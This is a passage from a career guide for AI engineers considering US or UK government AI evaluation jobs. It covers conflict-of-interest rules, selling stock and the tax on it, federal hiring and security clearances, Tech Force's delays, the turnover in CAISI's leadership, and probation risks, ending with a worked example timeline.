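Policy and evaluation work is harder to split into parts an official can and cannot do. Section 208 can apply to a rule that names no company, if the rule focuses on a small group such as the developers of the most advanced models. A new CAISI evaluator who still owned $600,000 of shares in one of those developers could not test its models, and might also have to avoid comparing it with its competitors or working on standards for the whole group. That would leave very little of the job. Someone with a large holding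 in a chipmaker would have the same problem working on export controls.

Small holdings in publicly traded companies can be exempt, but the limits are in the tens of thousands of dollars. An agency can also grant a written waiver if it decides the interest is too small to affect the person's judgement. As LawAI pointed out before the opinion came out, ethics offices may have to review each conflict separately, and the outcome can change when someone moves to a new project.

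Before accepting, you can ask the hiring manager for the team's last ten pieces of work and cross out those that would have affected your company. If the remaining work isn't why you wanted the job, it would be better to sell your shares or look for a different post.

### Selling shares and returning to industry

Selling your shares removes the conflict they create, but it can bring a large tax bill. A certificate of divestiture lets an executive branch employee postpone the capital gains tax when they have to sell to avoid a conflict. The employee applies through their agency's ethics office, and the Office of Government Ethics must issue the certificate before the sale. After selling, the employee has 60 days to put the money into US Treasury securities or diversified funds. Someone with a $300,000 gain, taxed at 15%, would postpone $45,000 of federal tax until they sold the new investments.

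The certificate does not postpone the income tax due when RSUs vest. People who sell before they join the government do not get the benefit, so it is worth speaking to the ethics office before selling anything. Private company shares may be hard to sell because the company may have to approve the buyer.

Even if they sell their stock, new executive branch employees normally have to stay out of specific matters involving a former employer, such as a contract or an investigation, for a year after leaving it, unless the agency gives permission. An agreed right to return to that employer also counts as an interest under section 208 for as long as the agreement lasts.

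Another law, section 207, limits what people do after they leave government. A former official can usually join an AI company, but can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on substantially. An official who negotiated a testing agreement with a developer could later work for that developer, but could not contact the government on its behalf about that agreement. For one year, senior officials also face limits on lobbying their old agency. In 2026 this applied from a basic salary of $197,220, $20 above the General Schedule maximum, so it mainly affects people in senior posts outside that scale. Officials who discuss a job with a company while still in office have to recuse themselves from matters affecting it.

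### Different rules in Congress and the UK

Congressional staff are subject to House or Senate ethics rules, not Sections 208 and 209. TechCongress fellows must follow these rules too, and may have to disclose their finances. TechCongress also makes fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through the finances of a partner or dependants. Senate rules generally require committee staff to sell substantial holdings that their committee's work could directly affect, unless the ethics committee allows staff to keep them. This could matter to an engineer with AI stock who wants to work for the Senate Commerce Committee.

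The March opinion does not apply in Congress, so a fellow who hopes their stock will keep vesting during leave should get written agreement from their employer, TechCongress and the relevant ethics committee. If all three agreed, the engineer in the example would lose $119,400 in a year instead of $299,400. Congressional staff cannot use certificates of divestiture.

UK civil servants have to declare any shares owned by them or their close family whose value they could increase through their official position. Their department can then tell them to sell the shares or manage them differently. Some need permission to take an outside job after they leave, and the government can impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban of up to two years. A recruit to UK AISI who still owns shares in an AI developer should ask which models they could test and whether these rules would affect a return to industry.

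### What to settle before accepting

A household budget is a good place to start, since it may rule out the job in an evening. A useful budget uses after-tax income, includes rent in Washington or London, and allows for several months without pay after a fixed term ends. If it balances only with the stock, you need a leave of absence and can't resign.

The next step is to get a written answer from your employer on whether RSUs vest during unpaid leave and what happens to them if you resign. You can then take that answer to the ethics office and ask what you would have to sell and which matters you would have to stay out of. Vesting dates also affect when to resign. An engineer with $180,000 a year vesting quarterly would lose $45,000 by resigning a week before a vesting date.

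Health cover is the third thing to work out, because it depends on whether you resign or take leave. Full-time agency employees can usually join a federal health plan. TechCongress fellows buy their own cover, and $425 a month may pay for only a small part of a family policy. People who leave a large employer can generally keep its plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the full premium.

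The next step is to negotiate the right to return. The agreement should specify the level of the job, the location and the date by which the employee must come back, and the ethics office should see it before the employee signs. The employee should resign only after receiving a final written offer and the ethics office's answer.

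## Getting through hiring and political change

In the US, the final written offer can arrive many months after the application. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to LawAI, and a security clearance takes two to six months or more. Meanwhile, a change of leadership or budget can alter or eliminate the job.

### The steps in federal hiring

Most civil service vacancies appear on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. Each announcement describes the "specialised experience" that applicants must have, usually at least a year of work at a level comparable to the grade below. Some announcements close as soon as a set number of people have applied, so it is best to apply in the first few days.

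Many private-sector applicants fail at the résumé. A human resources specialist, who may know nothing about machine learning, usually compares it with the announcement before any engineer sees it. The specialist is looking for evidence of the required experience and may not recognise it in industry shorthand. Federal résumés also need the start and end month of each job and the hours worked per week, and agencies now generally want no more than two pages. For an announcement that asks for experience in testing software for security flaws, an engineer might make this change:

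> **Industry version:** Owned red-teaming for agent platform. Shipped eval harness adopted org-wide.
>
> **Federal version:** Senior security engineer, March 2021 to present, 40 hours a week. Led four engineers who tested AI systems for security flaws. Designed the tests, ran them on 14 releases and wrote the reports that managers used to decide whether to release each one.

The second version takes more room, so older jobs have to shrink to a line each.

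The assessment may be a questionnaire, a technical test, an interview with a specialist or a mix of these. Applicants who understate their experience on a questionnaire can be eliminated at this stage, though their résumés must support whatever they claim. The human resources office then sends the hiring manager a list of eligible candidates, known as a certificate. Veterans' preference puts many veterans ahead of other candidates with similar ratings.

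Candidates who make the list may still not get a job, because the manager can choose someone else or hire nobody. In the ten years before the Presidential Management Fellows programme closed in 2025, about half of its finalists never got a federal post, even though OPM had already vetted them. LawAI suggests two reasons. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring may have led finalists to take other work.

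A chosen candidate first gets a tentative offer, which depends on a background check. Every new employee goes through a check, but only people who need classified information need a clearance, and they cannot apply for one without an agency's sponsorship. Clearance applicants must list about ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as foreign travel and contacts. Foreign business ties can lengthen the investigation, so a founder with overseas investors should gather names and dates before the offer comes. Some CAISI posts may not need a clearance, because the tests that NIST assigns to the center are unclassified.

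The ethics review often comes too late to help someone decide whether to resign from their current job. Many new employees file their financial disclosure within 30 days of starting work, so a candidate with company stock should ask the ethics office about it as soon as the tentative offer arrives. The final offer follows the checks, and the first day is usually at the start of a two-week pay period.

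### Faster hiring

Agencies can skip some of these steps. Schedule A, the authority Tech Force uses, lets them hire without formally rating and ranking every applicant. Direct-hire authority does something similar for jobs with a shortage of candidates, including some technical jobs. LawAI thought Tech Force's own technical assessment and interviews might add only a few weeks.

Neither authority speeds up a clearance, but an interim clearance can let someone start work months earlier if an initial review raises no concerns. Agencies use interim clearances unevenly, and LawAI suspects that agencies overestimate the chance that the final clearance will be refused. Political appointees have sometimes received clearances within days or weeks when senior officials treated the case as urgent. A mid-level engineer can't count on that, but can ask the hiring manager whether the agency uses interim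 clearances for the post and how long its last few recruits waited.

### Tech Force's first year

Tech Force ran late even though it had a fast hiring authority, White House backing and central screening of applicants. In December 2025, Kupor said the program might reach its goal of 1,000 people by the end of March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*. The table combines later figures from FedScoop and from Alder (2026), in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*.

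| Date in 2026 | Hiring | People who had started |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | OPM had offered agencies more than 700 candidates | None reported |
| Late May | 180 to 200 hired | About 10 |
| June | No new figure | About 60 |
| 17 November | No new figure | About 500 |

The late May figures came 114 days after first-round applications closed, so nearly all of the first recruits waited longer than ordinary hiring is supposed to take. At the time, the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, expected more than 100 people to have started by June.

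Officials gave several reasons. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that human resources staff were confused about which rules applied. For example, agencies normally have to give priority to federal employees who have lost their jobs, but not under Tech Force's hiring authority. He also said agencies were not used to hiring from a central list. Eric Sidle, chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, said agencies' personnel offices were handling Tech Force alongside other priorities. His department had spent time overhauling its hiring process and had only just reached background checks in late May.

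The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on administrative leave over the post, a risk for anyone used to criticising their employer's processes in public.

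OPM says it hires on a rolling basis and will reach its goal. In November Kupor said the programme was "going really well". That is reasonable compared with earlier efforts, since the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year. But Tech Force was still only halfway to a target he had hoped to meet by spring. These totals are also a poor guide for experienced managers, because most recruits are junior. Kupor counted only three or four managers going through onboarding in late May.

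### Selection and vetting at UK AISI

Technical applicants to UK AISI send a CV and a short written statement, according to AISI's *Careers*. They then do one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leadership. Applicants for other roles have two to four interviews and sometimes a presentation or a written task. AISI does not require the rigid answer format common in civil service interviews, in which candidates describe a situation, a task, an action and a result.

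The institute is now more definite about nationality than in its older advertisements. It says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. People in other roles have to meet the civil service nationality rules.

Vetting can still rule out someone who hasn't lived in the UK long enough. AISI says that a counter-terrorist check and security check clearance usually require two or more years of recent UK residence, which is shorter than the period in the general guidance. Developed vetting, the highest of the three levels, usually requires at least ten years. An American engineer who has never lived in Britain could therefore get a visa and still be ineligible for a post that needs security check clearance. They might instead take an AISI post that doesn't require vetting, then apply for a more sensitive one after two years in London.

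Not every role needs vetting, and each job advertisement states the requirement. It is worth asking before the last interview whether you could start while the vetting is under way and what would happen to the job if you didn't pass.

### Collin Burns and the leadership of CAISI

A candidate can get through every step of hiring and still lose the job for political reasons. The best-known recent case is Collin Burns, who was briefly the Commerce Department's choice to run CAISI in April 2026.

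Reports differ on whether Burns had started. An earlier version of Mitchell's story said he would leave CAISI, and the corrected version said he was still in onboarding. According to a summary by MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that he was asked to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that he was "ousted just four days into his tenure". The disagreement may partly be about whether onboarding counts as being in the job.

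The Commerce Department did not give Anthropic as the reason. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman said Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, would bring the scientific leadership the center needed. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. But the *Post*'s explanation is plausible, because the administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI.

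Burns's LinkedIn profile listed December 2024 as the start of his job at Anthropic. On a typical four-year stock award, someone who resigns after 16 months loses about two-thirds of the shares, and the company has no duty to restore them if the government changes its mind. Burns was up for a prominent post, and most evaluators will attract far less attention. Still, before resigning, anyone coming from a company in conflict with the administration should ask the hiring official who else has to approve the appointment and whether those people know about the employer.

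When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

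Two former officials said in the same report that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could politicise the center's findings, while others think it could bring more influence and money to the center, which has a budget of $10 million a year. The center had also stopped publishing its research. An evaluator who wants to build a reputation by publishing should ask what the team has released in the past six months and who approves publication. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law. That would make CAISI harder to abolish but wouldn't prevent turnover among its directors.

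### Staff cuts and probation

The government is recruiting technologists after losing many of them. FedScoop reported that OPM's data showed a loss of more than 16,500 people in IT roles between President Trump's return to office and May 2026. Nextgov/FCW put the number of technology employees pushed out at almost 20,000.

The workforce of 22 large federal agencies fell by nearly 256,000, or 11%, during 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The Commerce Department shrank by 15%, and the General Services Administration, which runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows, by 37%. OPM lost about a third of its staff, which may help explain why it had difficulty with a large new hiring programme. The administration presented the cuts as a way to make the government smaller and more efficient. Of the people who left, 83% retired or resigned, including about 129,000 who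 accepted paid leave in return for agreeing to go.

New employees have the least protection. They usually serve a probationary or trial period of one or two years, and until 2025 agencies had to consider their performance and conduct when deciding whether to keep them. An executive order in April 2025 let agencies also consider their own needs, goals and efficiency. The administration treats probation as the last stage of hiring, when employees must show that keeping them would serve the public interest. To keep someone, an agency must now certify this in the final 30 days of probation. It no longer has to tell employees it dismisses what was wrong with their work.

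OPM told GAO for *Federal Workforce* (2026), published in June, that dismissed probationers have no right to appeal until its proposed rule is final. The rule would allow appeals on a few grounds, such as discrimination over party politics or marital status. Someone on a two-year term with a two-year trial period would have this weak protection for the whole job.

Roughly 3% of probationary employees at the 11 agencies that GAO examined were forced out in 2025. About 19% left for any reason, compared with 15% of all employees, and fewer than a fifth of the probationary departures were involuntary. At the Commerce Department, 28% of probationary employees left for any reason, compared with 21% of all staff. These figures include people on probation after a promotion to manager, so they do not measure the risk to outside recruits alone. Some people who resigned may also have expected to lose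 their jobs.

Hiring restrictions were still in force in June 2026, with exemptions for areas such as national security and public safety. Agencies hired about 127,000 people in 2025 despite the restrictions. A candidate should ask whether the post already has an exemption and whether the agency has the money to fund it for the full term.

### An example timeline

Suppose a security engineer in Seattle applies for a federal evaluation job that requires a clearance and is based in the Washington area. Their stock vests on the 15th of February, May, August and November. The dates below are invented and based on a clearance that takes about four months.

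| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Applies | Saves a copy of the announcement |
| Mid-February | Takes a technical assessment | Starts listing past addresses and foreign contacts |
| 8 March | Reaches the list of eligible candidates | Keeps applying for other jobs |
| 26 March | Receives a tentative offer | Negotiates pay and sends the stock agreement to the ethics office, but does not resign, sell shares or give up the Seattle flat |
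| 9 April | Submits the security forms | Asks about an interim clearance |
| Mid-May | Gets the ethics office's written answer | Asks their employer about leave and a right to return |
| 6 August | Receives the clearance and final offer | Checks every condition in writing |
| 9 August | Gives notice | Sets 27 August as the last day, after the August vesting date |
| Early September | Moves to Washington | Takes a short lease |
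| 20 September | Starts work | Stays out of matters affecting the shares and applies for a certificate of divestiture |
| November | Receives the certificate | Sells the shares |

The whole process takes 36 weeks. Without the clearance, the engineer might have started in late April. An interim clearance could let the engineer start in June, but they would then leave their current job before the government made its final decision.

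Before giving notice on 9 August, the engineer should have the final offer in writing, including the grade, step, salary, start date, type of appointment and length of probation. They should also have confirmation of the clearance, the ethics office's answer and their employer's terms for leaving or returning. If the job depends on an exemption from the hiring restrictions, the agency should confirm that too. A manager's assurance by phone is not enough for any of these.

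Some risks remain even with all the paperwork. The agency could postpone the start date after the engineer has left their old job. The federal financial year begins on 1 October, so if Congress has not agreed funding by then, the engineer could be on unpaid leave after less than two weeks at work. A new director could change the team's projects or stop it publishing. With a one-year probation, the agency would decide in August or September 2028 whether to keep the engineer, and until then it could dismiss them for reasons unrelated to their work. A short lease and several months' savings would limit the damage. A written right to return to the old employer would limit it further, but the engineer would have to keep recusing themselves from matters that affect that employer.
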